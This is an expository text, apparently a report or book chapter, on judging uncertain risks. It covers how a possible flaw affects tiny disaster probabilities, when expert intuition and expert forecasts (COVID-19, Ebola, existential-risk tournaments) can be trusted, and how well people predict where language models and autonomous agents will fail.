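P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a reader agrees with them that the analysis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, but thinks that the disaster would then have only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening. In powers of ten, the calculation is

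10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so a smaller figure in the report would hardly change the answer. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who, speaking about whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Putting that number into the example in place of one in a billion would still give about one in ten million.

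The possibility of a flaw matters much less when the estimate is larger. If the report had put the probability of disaster at 10%, the same doubts would change that to 9.99%. They could also lower a very high estimate, but they raise a tiny one because almost any probability of disaster under a flawed analysis is higher than one in a billion.

Serious flaws in published papers are not rare. *Probing the Improbable* cites an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. An analysis can also leave something out even when its arithmetic is correct. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to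 8 megatons. It reached 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one ingredient, a form of lithium.

A flawed analysis can still reach the right conclusion. Before an earlier collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists argued that such machines were safe because natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Five years after it opened, two researchers pointed out that this reasoning overlooked a selection effect: however often planets are destroyed, anyone able to ask the question must live on one that survived. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Finding the flaw did not reveal a greater danger, so the chance of a disaster when a safety argument is flawed may be very small.

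Nobody knows how small, which is the main objection to the calculation. The reader in the example guessed the last two numbers. If she had guessed a one in 100 chance of disaster when the analysis is flawed, the answer would have been one in 100,000. With a guess of one in a million, it would have been two in a billion. Changing this one guess can change the answer 5,000-fold, so the method is little help to someone who wants to know the actual risk.

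*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that decisions about risk commonly depend on rough and contested probabilities, and that people have to use them when they must choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. Ignoring the last two numbers is also a guess, because a reader who accepts one in a billion at face value in effect assumes that a flaw is impossible or would make no difference.

Sometimes a reference class can supply one of the numbers. Slovic and colleagues reported in 1980 that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled. Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-million risk for a new dam, and there is a 1% chance that their analysis is badly wrong. If it is, the best remaining estimate is the record of other dams, and

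0.01 × 1/300 = 1 in 30,000

This is about 33 times the engineers' figure, and only the 1% is a guess. Colliders have no similar record of disasters, so the argument is much less informative about them. It gives good reason to distrust a figure of one in a billion, but it can't provide a reliable replacement.

Critics also worry that if tiny guessed probabilities count, a person could stop any project by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Probing the Improbable* answers with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. This answer works for the pencil, but it is less helpful for a new technology that could conceivably cause harm when there is no evidence about how likely that harm is.

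Analysts can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed argument by finding a second one that doesn't depend on it. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. It argued that any tiny black hole should vanish almost at once, and that if some did last and could grow dangerously fast, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But multiplying the two probabilities has the same weakness as multiplying the failure rates of the cable car's brakes, because both arguments can fail together if they depend on the same mistaken piece of physics.

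## Whether expertise carries over to new risks

Few people can check an argument about black holes, so most have to decide how far to trust the physicists who make it. The walker who meets a strange snake faces a smaller version of this problem. She could phone a zoologist who has handled snakes for 20 years, and his judgment of an ordinary snake would be much more reliable than hers. But if this kind of snake is new to him too, it isn't clear how much his experience helps, and he may sound as confident as usual.

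### How experts judge by recognition

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how far to trust experts' intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments that exposed mistakes in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who often judge well in seconds. The two worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains when an expert's intuition deserves trust.

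Klein's account began with a study of how the commanders of firefighting crews choose a plan when they have no time to compare many options. The commanders usually thought of only one plan, though Klein and his two colleagues had expected them to compare two. Suppose a commander arrives at a house with smoke pouring from the kitchen window. She has seen many such fires, and she immediately thinks of taking a hose in through the back door, which worked in those. She imagines carrying out this plan, and if she foresees a problem, she changes it. If she can't fix the problem, she moves on to the next plan that occurs to her. She acts on the first one that seems likely to work. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

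Chess masters seem to find good moves in a similar way. Researchers have estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

Experts often can't say what they are recognising. Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers talked through particular cases with them and listed the signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with 20 years on adult wards might have thought those babies were well.

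This kind of recognition is similar to the swimmer's comparison of a new jellyfish with those she remembers, but the commander has many more cases to draw on and has learned which features matter.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition can become skilled only under two conditions. The environment must have valid cues, meaning stable links between what people can observe and what happens next. People must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

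Firefighting largely meets both conditions, since a building usually gives signs before it collapses and the commander soon finds out whether she read them correctly. Picking individual shares fails the first, because any public information that could predict a share's price would already have moved it. Long-term political forecasting seems to fail as well, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better at it than people who just read newspapers. Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but their skill earns them money over many hands.

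Feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century doctor who had frequent intuitions about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Even accurate feedback doesn't help people who ignore it. Wright and colleagues report in their review that blackjack dealers saw thousands of hands every week but were no better calibrated than other people about how often certain hands come up, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention.

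The same professional can meet the conditions in one task but not in another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors may be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A job title is therefore a poor guide to whether someone's intuition about a particular danger is reliable.

### Why an expert can stay confident in a new situation

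A new situation can remove either condition. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding on its structural supports. There may have been signs that the building was about to fall, but the firefighters had never had a chance to learn them.

In other cases, a cue that people have learned stops working. Suppose that in one house fire in five the floor is about to give way. In the commander's experience, the floor feels spongy in 80% of those fires and in 10% of the others. If the floor feels firm, the chance that it is about to give way is

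(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 5%

She then enters a house with a new kind of floor that always feels firm until it breaks. Feeling firm is no longer evidence that the floor is safe, so the chance that it will break is still 20%. From experience, she would estimate 5%, and she has no more reason to feel uneasy than she would in an older house.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is accurate because it depends heavily on how well the evidence fits together, and unreliable evidence can fit together very well. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted how candidates did there, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

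Klein reasonably replies that good experts notice when something is odd. Some doctors can sense that a patient's symptoms fit no disease they know and start a deliberate search for the cause. Engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to answer questions outside their field. Klein thinks people in such jobs know their limits because they use standard methods, get clear feedback and face consequences when they are wrong. Kahneman had studied people such as financial analysts and psychotherapists, who get good feedback on their short-term judgements but little on their long-term ones. They can easily mistake skill at short-term judgements for skill at long-term ones.

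The two men reconcile these views by distinguishing anomalies in a situation from flaws in one's own thinking. Experts can often detect anomalies, but they are not good at telling which of their intuitions come from real skill. An expert's sense that something is wrong is therefore worth taking seriously, but her sense that everything is fine is much weaker evidence when the situation may have changed.

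### The case for experts and the case against them

Kahneman's side can cite many studies that compare experts with simple formulas. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, for example on whether a patient would become violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found the formulas more accurate in 63, the experts more accurate in 8, and no real difference in the other 65.

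One reason is that people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians used the results of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a formula to imitate each clinician and tried it on new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A clinician may judge the same test results differently on different days, and using a formula removes that inconsistency.

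Klein's side objects that these contests favour the formulas because they mostly involve noisy problems with weak cues, where nobody predicts well and consistency matters a lot. Fire commanders and nurses work with stronger cues, and somebody has to discover a cue before anyone can put it into a formula. The two sides also judge professionals by different standards. Klein's colleagues usually compare a professional with the best people in the same job, while Kahneman's compare her with the best possible formula, so even an excellent professional can disappoint Kahneman's side.

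Expert judgment and formulas both have weaknesses when a risk is new. Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by asking their colleagues, which works only if the colleagues can see who gets good results. If nobody learns the results, the colleagues may simply be picking the most persuasive person. Kahneman and Klein agree that building a formula requires a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, and a truly new risk provides neither. Meehl's studies are therefore a good reason to doubt experts' confidence, but they don't provide a formula to replace experts when the danger is unlike anything on record.

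### Direct comparisons of experts with the public

People who assess rare dangers for a living hardly ever find out whether they were right, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions they may not judge them much better than anyone else. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately, or even differently.

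This finding is weaker than it sounds because only one of the nine studies checked the answers against real figures. The others compared the two groups' opinions, which can't show who was closer to the truth. The experts and the public also tended to differ in traits such as age, sex and education, which affect how risky people think things are. The review therefore shows that nobody had established that experts judge risk more accurately, but it leaves open whether they do.

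The exception was the study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, which compared experts with members of the League of Women Voters and other laypeople. The experts' risk ratings correlated 0.92 with yearly deaths, while the ratings of three groups of laypeople correlated between 0.50 and 0.62. But there were only 15 experts, including a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, who are unlikely to have known much about both mountain climbing and spray cans. The experts and the laypeople probably also understood "risk" differently.

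Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, designed a fairer test. They recruited life insurance underwriters, whose job is to judge how likely people are to die, and asked them and a group of students directly about deaths from various causes. Both groups put the causes in roughly the right order. The underwriters did better on several measures, but only slightly. Both groups overestimated the chances of dying from these causes and underestimated how much deadlier some were than others.

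Underwriters may learn so little because of how they are assessed in training. Wright and colleagues explain that senior underwriters assess juniors by how closely the juniors' judgements match their own. A judgement may not be tested until 20 years later, when a customer dies with five years left on the policy. Until then, a trainee can be assessed well even if she is repeating her boss's mistakes.

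Some professionals don't have this problem. American weather forecasters have excellent calibration, and for some kinds of weather their probabilities have been more accurate than the available statistical methods. They make forecasts constantly, soon learn whether it rained, and don't affect the weather by forecasting it. Skilled bridge players are also well calibrated. In a 1994 review of studies of expert judgement, Bolger and Wright found good performance in six studies and poor performance in nine. They thought the difference depended mainly on whether the task was part of the experts' normal work and whether it could be learned.

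### How knowledge of causes can help

An expert doesn't always need to have seen a situation before. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge of a new design will hold a lorry because steel follows the same laws in a new bridge as in an old one. Rae and Alexander use this point to explain where expertise is likely to help with safety risks. They describe three advantages an expert might have:

- She may have information that other people lack, such as a company's private accident records.
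- She may understand the causes that produce the outcome, as the engineer does.
- She may be unusually good at forecasting in general, whatever the subject.

Private information and general forecasting skill are most useful when the past is a good guide to the future. Understanding causes can help even when the past is not a good guide, so it is the most promising of the three for judging a new danger. Rae and Alexander think experts deserve special weight only where the causes are local and well understood. For example, physicists can calculate how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect the world's temperature, but that knowledge doesn't help them predict how governments will respond.

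Many safety questions mix the two kinds of problem. An engineer may know exactly how hot a battery has to get before it catches fire, but she can still easily misjudge the risk of a fire, because that also depends on whether owners use cheap chargers.

Others doubt that deep knowledge helps even this much. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong argued that people need a little knowledge of a subject to understand a forecasting problem, but that further knowledge doesn't make their forecasts more accurate. That seems plausible for elections or share prices, but much less so for bridges, where choosing the beams takes more than a basic knowledge of engineering.

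Rae and Alexander are particularly doubtful about expert estimates of very rare failures. Safety standards for critical equipment set target failure rates so low that nobody could run the equipment long enough to confirm them. Experts who say a design meets the target will never learn whether they were right. According to Rae and Alexander, these experts are really endorsing the design and the way the engineers checked it, even if they express this as a probability.

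They also report that experts lose their advantage over laypeople when nobody knows the answer yet, and may become more overconfident because they overestimate how useful their knowledge of past cases is. A few years later, the COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to test this.

### Forecasts of COVID-19 in Britain

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople to predict how bad the pandemic would be by the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. The researchers also looked separately at the quarter of laypeople who had done best on a test of numeracy. These were the typical answers:

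| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Later figure | Experts' median | Numerate laypeople's median | All laypeople's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | 6,385,254 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The number of deaths is the only later figure that comes from a count. The others depend on a research team's estimate of how deadly the virus was.

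The experts were more accurate on all four questions, though both groups predicted far too few deaths. The laypeople forecast deaths better than they understood the disease. Their medians in the table were about 26 times too low for infections and more than three times too high for the death rate among infected people in Britain. These errors partly offset each other, so their forecast of deaths was fairly close to the experts'.

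For each question, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. Depending on the question, the experts' ranges contained it 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 10% to 27% for numerate laypeople and 8% to 20% for all laypeople. A perfectly calibrated person would expect three of their four ranges to contain the true answer. The experts averaged 1.8 and the laypeople 0.5.

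These results contradict the broad claim that experts have no advantage when the answer is still unknown, because the experts were more accurate and less overconfident. They fit the narrower claim that experts do better when they know something useful. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on the death rates simply because they had seen early estimates that the public hadn't. The experts' lead over numerate laypeople was smallest for the number of deaths. The typical expert's forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 2.5, and the typical numerate layperson's by a factor of 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

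The researchers recruited the survey's experts through social media and didn't verify their jobs. Most of the experts probably answered quickly, without running a model. Everyone gave a best guess before giving a range, which tends to make ranges too narrow, and the survey asked only four related questions about one pandemic. Scientists who advise governments might do better, but the study doesn't show whether they do.

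Experts can also overestimate a disease. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, only 37% of published predictions of deaths came within 50% of the true number, and many of the others were far too high. Even four of the seven "best case" predictions were too high. In both outbreaks, the experts' ranges were too narrow.

Similar overconfidence appears in many professions. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lin and Bier of 27 studies, most of which asked experienced professionals about real problems in their own fields. The review covered about 5,000 ranges that were meant to contain the truth 90% of the time. In every study, they did so less often. But people were underconfident on some questions, and a study of more than 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts also found underconfidence, possibly because the analysts had to answer for their mistakes. In Tetlock's research, the experts whom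 journalists and officials consulted most often tended to be the most overconfident.

### How American experts did week by week

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports on 13 weekly surveys of specialists in modelling infectious disease, run between February and May 2020. Forty-one specialists took part, about 19 of them in a typical week, and the researchers averaged their probabilities into one combined forecast. The repeated surveys show how the experts' forecasts changed as they learned.

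Every week, the experts predicted how many cases the United States would have reported by the weekend. On average, the middle of the combined forecast was 51% too low in the first four surveys and 2.5% off in the other nine, although errors in opposite directions could partly cancel in the second figure. The improvement began around the time the researchers started sending the experts feedback on their earlier predictions, which fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions. But the experts also had more data by then, the growth in cases had slowed by April, and the researchers had changed how they asked the question, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from these other explanations.

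McAndrew and Reich compared individual experts with an imaginary "unskilled forecaster" who treats every number between the experts' lowest and highest predictions as equally likely. The typical expert did worse than this forecaster in each of the first five surveys, but better in seven of the last eight.

Accounts seem to conflict on whether the experts were overconfident. McAndrew and Reich report that the combined forecast's 90% ranges contained the true number of cases in all 13 weeks, and suggest that the ranges may have been too wide. Recchia and colleagues point out that the 80% ranges published at the time missed badly in two weeks of March. The range for 29 March, for example, was 10,500 to 81,500 cases. The true figure was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 experts had thought plausible.

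Both accounts can be right. A 90% range is wider than an 80% range, and a combined range also includes the few experts who expected something much worse than the rest. The group's forecast can therefore cover the truth even when most of its members are overconfident. If each range had exactly a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the weeks were independent, all 13 would contain it about 25% of the time, so getting 13 out of 13 doesn't show that the ranges were too wide.

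The experts were more useful on the longer-term question of how many Americans would die by the end of 2020. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 had died, their combined forecast gave about a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths. McAndrew and Reich used a final count of 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000. The middle of the experts' forecast was also too low, but the full forecast showed that a catastrophe was quite likely.

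### Experts and models in an Ebola outbreak

Unlike COVID-19, which was new to everyone, Ebola was already familiar to specialists, so they could draw on experience and mainly had to judge where it would appear next. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, tested 15 specialists near the end of the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each month from November 2019 to March 2020, the researchers interviewed some of them about how many cases various local health zones would have the following month. An expert placed 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability, on a scale of possible case numbers.

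The researchers compared the answers with two mathematical models. The better one treated the spread of disease between two zones a little like gravity:

strength of the link = (population of the first zone × population of the second) / distance^k

The researchers estimated k from the recent cases. If k were 2, doubling the distance between two zones would cut the link to a quarter of its strength. The other model allowed the disease to spread only between neighbouring zones.

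Overall, the experts' combined forecast and the models had similar Brier scores. The models were better at predicting which zones would have at least two cases, and slightly better at ranking the zones by risk. No expert consistently beat the others. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts, since some gave their forecasts up to two weeks before the month began, while the models used data up to the last day.

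The experts expected too many zones to have a small number of cases and too few to have a large number, and 12 of the 15 experts showed this pattern over the whole study. Munday and colleagues think the experts were cautious about the virus reaching new places but confident that health workers would contain it quickly, as had usually happened earlier in the outbreak. The town of Beni had 22 cases in January, though the experts had put the chance of 20 or more at zero. They may not have thought this was impossible, because the smallest chance above zero that each could state with the chips was 5%. Even so, their experience of small flare-ups seems to have made them underestimate a large one.

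The experts did better where they could use knowledge the models lacked. They broadly and correctly expected no cases in March, a month when the models did badly. They could also name zones outside the main list that worried them, and their combined forecast for these was better than the models' in every month. This advantage is easy to exaggerate, because only two unlisted zones later had a real flare-up, and just two of the ten experts interviewed that month had named them. Seven had named another zone, Oicha, which had no such flare-up.

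### Experts and skilled forecasters on wider risks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, included both experts and superforecasters, whose skill is in forecasting generally. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known outcomes.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on questions about progress in artificial intelligence. They had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%, though both groups had expected slower progress. Knowing the field may have helped the experts. They may instead have expected technology in general to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. That expectation would have been wrong for climate technology, where forecasters expected more progress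 than there was.

Individual experts and superforecasters generally did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's because guesses that were too high partly offset guesses that were too low. But on artificial intelligence, most participants were wrong in the same direction, which taking the median can't correct.

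Accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk, so these results don't settle which group to believe about human extinction.

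## How well people predict where an autonomous system will fail

An overseer first judges risk before the system starts work, when she decides which jobs to give it and in what conditions. Suppose an office manager gets a software agent that can pay invoices, book travel and answer customers. She can't test it on everything, so she checks that it pays a few invoices correctly and guesses what else it can do. She may underestimate the agent and waste a useful tool, or give it work it can't do reliably and have to catch its mistakes.

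The manager would judge a new employee in much the same way. Someone who handles complicated invoices can almost certainly copy out an address, because in people those abilities go together. But she has had decades of feedback about people and hardly any about this agent, so her intuition about the agent lacks the practice that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needed.

Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* why comparing an autonomous system with a person can mislead a manager about where it will fail. People usually reason about causes and apply common sense to new cases. Systems that learn statistically from data rely mostly on correlations and struggle with cases unlike those in their training data. A manager can still read an invoice with a new layout, but a system that has learned to find the total in the bottom right-hand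 corner may pay the wrong amount.

### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people extend a judgement from one question to another. They studied large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their "human generalization function" describes what a person expects of a model after seeing one of its answers:

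b(x | x′, f)

This is the probability she gives to model f answering question x correctly, once she has seen how it answered a different question, x′.

Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could change their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects including law, moral philosophy and arithmetic.

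In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate. People may see no link between a question about a television sitcom and one about arithmetic, for example. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 examples.

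People's inferences followed a pattern that BERT could learn. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, it could tell which was which 81% of the time. Its predictions also suggest that people change their estimates more often after a model answers wrongly than after it answers correctly. The average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour has little effect on whether people expect the model to get chemistry right, but a wrong one makes them doubt its answers on chemistry too.

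Judging a system by its answers to related questions, as one might sensibly judge a person, often failed with Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023. After people saw the model correctly track which positions some footballers were playing in, they became more confident that it could solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong. The model also correctly answered a question about the philosopher David Hume's view of morality, then failed to recognise which of two simple actions was clearly wrong.

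### When a more capable model does worse

A model that can do more may give worse results if people use it for the wrong things. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first.

Suppose a user tries both models on arithmetic and multivariable calculus. She correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic. She also concludes that the second can do single-variable calculus, since it has managed something harder. She then gives the first model 100 arithmetic questions, and the second 100 questions of each of the three kinds. If each right answer gains one point, the results depend on what a mistake costs:

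| Model | Right | Wrong | Total if a mistake costs 1 point | Total if a mistake costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic and multivariable calculus | 200 | 100 | 100 | −800 |

The second model can answer every question the first can, and 100 more, but it is far worse for this user when mistakes have serious consequences.

To find out whether real models have this problem, the researchers gave eight of them a score based on how well people's expectations would match their answers. If b is the person's estimate that the model will be right, a question adds b to the score when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. A larger α makes mistakes count for more, and suits a user who relies on the model only when her confidence is above α/(1 + α). If α is 1, she needs 50% confidence, and if α is 99, she needs 99%. The researchers then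 divided each total by the highest possible one. These are the scores for four of the models:

| Model | 50% confidence needed | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, ranked first when mistakes mattered little but last when they mattered most. The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

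The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the 99% level, a model's score is almost entirely the average probability of failure that people would have given to the questions it got wrong. This average was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a difference that may be due to chance. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes nearly all the credit GPT-4 should get for making fewer mistakes, so GPT-4 could have the lowest score and still do the least harm. The estimates at this stage came from using BERT to imitate the survey answers, rather than from observing which questions people chose to give each model.

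Judging by the scores, people would have given each of the eight models about a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 failed less often than the weaker models, but its failures were no easier to predict.

### Judging a machine by what people find hard

The user in the calculus example assumed that what is easy for people is easy for a machine. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls this habit human projection and traces it to how people judge one another.

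Suppose a teacher doesn't know whether a new pupil is strong or weak at maths, and thinks the two equally likely. Strong pupils get 99% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones right, while weak pupils get 85% and 30%. If the pupil fails an easy problem, the chance that she is strong falls to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.15) = 6%

If she fails a hard one, it falls only to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.70) = 22%

Success, unlike failure, is more informative on a hard problem. Solving a hard problem raises the chance that the pupil is strong to 73%, compared with only 54% for an easy one. The teacher is right to be more alarmed by failure on an easy problem and more impressed by success on a hard one, but only because pupils' results follow this pattern.

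Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5, the version available in August 2023, on 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by how many adults got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty. A mistake on an easy problem was therefore no stronger evidence of poor overall performance than a mistake on a hard one.

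The researchers then asked 911 people to predict how likely ChatGPT was to solve problems of varying difficulty, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, but it solved about 80% of both. They expected difficulty to matter about half as much for ChatGPT as another group did for people. After seeing one of its answers, they lost more confidence if it had failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more if it had solved a hard problem than an easy one.

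The same habit can make people reject a system that works well. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested Dewey, a chatbot for parents that is mostly accurate but sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is as useless as advice on baby food, but it is more like a mistake a person would make. About 900 parents and expectant parents saw real examples of one kind of mistake or the other. The researchers later let them choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who had seen the more humanlike mistakes and 39% of the others. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use it, or roughly 15 people and 6, so the evidence on actual use is weak.

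A strange mistake can still be a useful warning. If Dewey once confused car seats with baby food, it might confuse other things in ways no parent would think to check for. The parents were wrong only if they concluded from the mistake that most of Dewey's answers were bad.

### Whether longer experience helps

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people learn a system's weaknesses as they use it. Each of 117 participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI. Half of the problems were "blue", which humans got right 78% of the time and the AI 66%. The other half were "green", which humans got right 23% of the time and the AI 66%. Participants saw each problem's colour and learned after each decision whether the human or AI they had chosen got it right. At the end, they chose who should do ten more problems of each colour.

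The best plan was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI. When the researchers presented the AI as human-like, with a name and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, 55% of participants chose this plan and 34% gave everything to the AI. When they presented the same AI as a "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave everything to the AI. People seem to have assumed that an AI that beat humans on hard problems would also beat them on easy ones, but less often when the AI seemed less like a person.

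People probably struggled for other reasons besides projection. Someone who divided the 30 blue problems equally would see only 15 results from humans and 15 from the AI, and in samples that small, the AI would do at least as well as the humans about 30% of the time by luck. Participants also had little reason to look closely, because giving the AI all of the last 20 problems would get about 13.2 right, compared with 14.4 under the best plan.

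In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people also never fully learned an AI agent's strengths and weaknesses. They expected its abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. These experiments were short, and someone who has used the same system every day for a year may know it much better, until an update changes it.

### Whether people can spot wrong answers

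Poor predictions would matter less if people could recognise a mistake when they saw one. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested both language models and the people checking their answers. They collected about 4.2 million answers from 32 models in three families: OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM models. The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming cities, answering science questions and reorganising information.

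Unlike Dreyfuss and Raux, Zhou and colleagues found that models generally did worse on questions that people considered harder. The disagreement may come from the range of difficulty tested. Dreyfuss and Raux used school problems that went no higher than high-school level, while Zhou and colleagues used additions of numbers with one to 100 digits. A link between difficulty and model errors can disappear within a narrow range even if it is obvious over a wide one. How hard people find a question is therefore a fair guide to where a language model will fail more often.

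How difficult a question seems to people is a poor guide to where a model won't fail at all. Researchers looked for a level of difficulty low enough for people to rely on the answers, and found almost none. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Wording also mattered, so a model might fail on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed on "3913 + 92 =".

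Newer models also gave users less warning when they failed. Early models often gave no usable answer to questions they couldn't handle, while later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer. Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and gives no usable answer to the other 40, while a new model answers 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. The new model is more accurate, but its user has twice as many wrong answers to catch.

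The researchers then asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. Participants rarely accepted wrong answers on easy additions and many anagrams, but their checking was reliable in few other areas. An anagram is easy to check even when it is hard to solve, because anyone can compare the letters. To check an answer about the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, a person has to know the correct answer or look it up. Participants also recognised that some questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong.

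Most of Zhou's participants were not experts. Ilievski and colleagues think a human expert can easily catch a language model's invented facts. That is plausible when the expert knows the relevant fact, but an overseer who uses a system to do work she can't do herself is in the same position as Zhou's participants. For her, an answer that is easy to check may be a better reason to hand over a job than a job that is easy to do.

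### When the cases change

A system can also start to fail because the conditions it meets now differ from those it was trained or tested in, which researchers call distribution shift. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) is about how people rely on a model under covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the mix of cases changes but the right answer for each kind of case stays the same. An example is a court using a model trained on older defendants' records for younger defendants.

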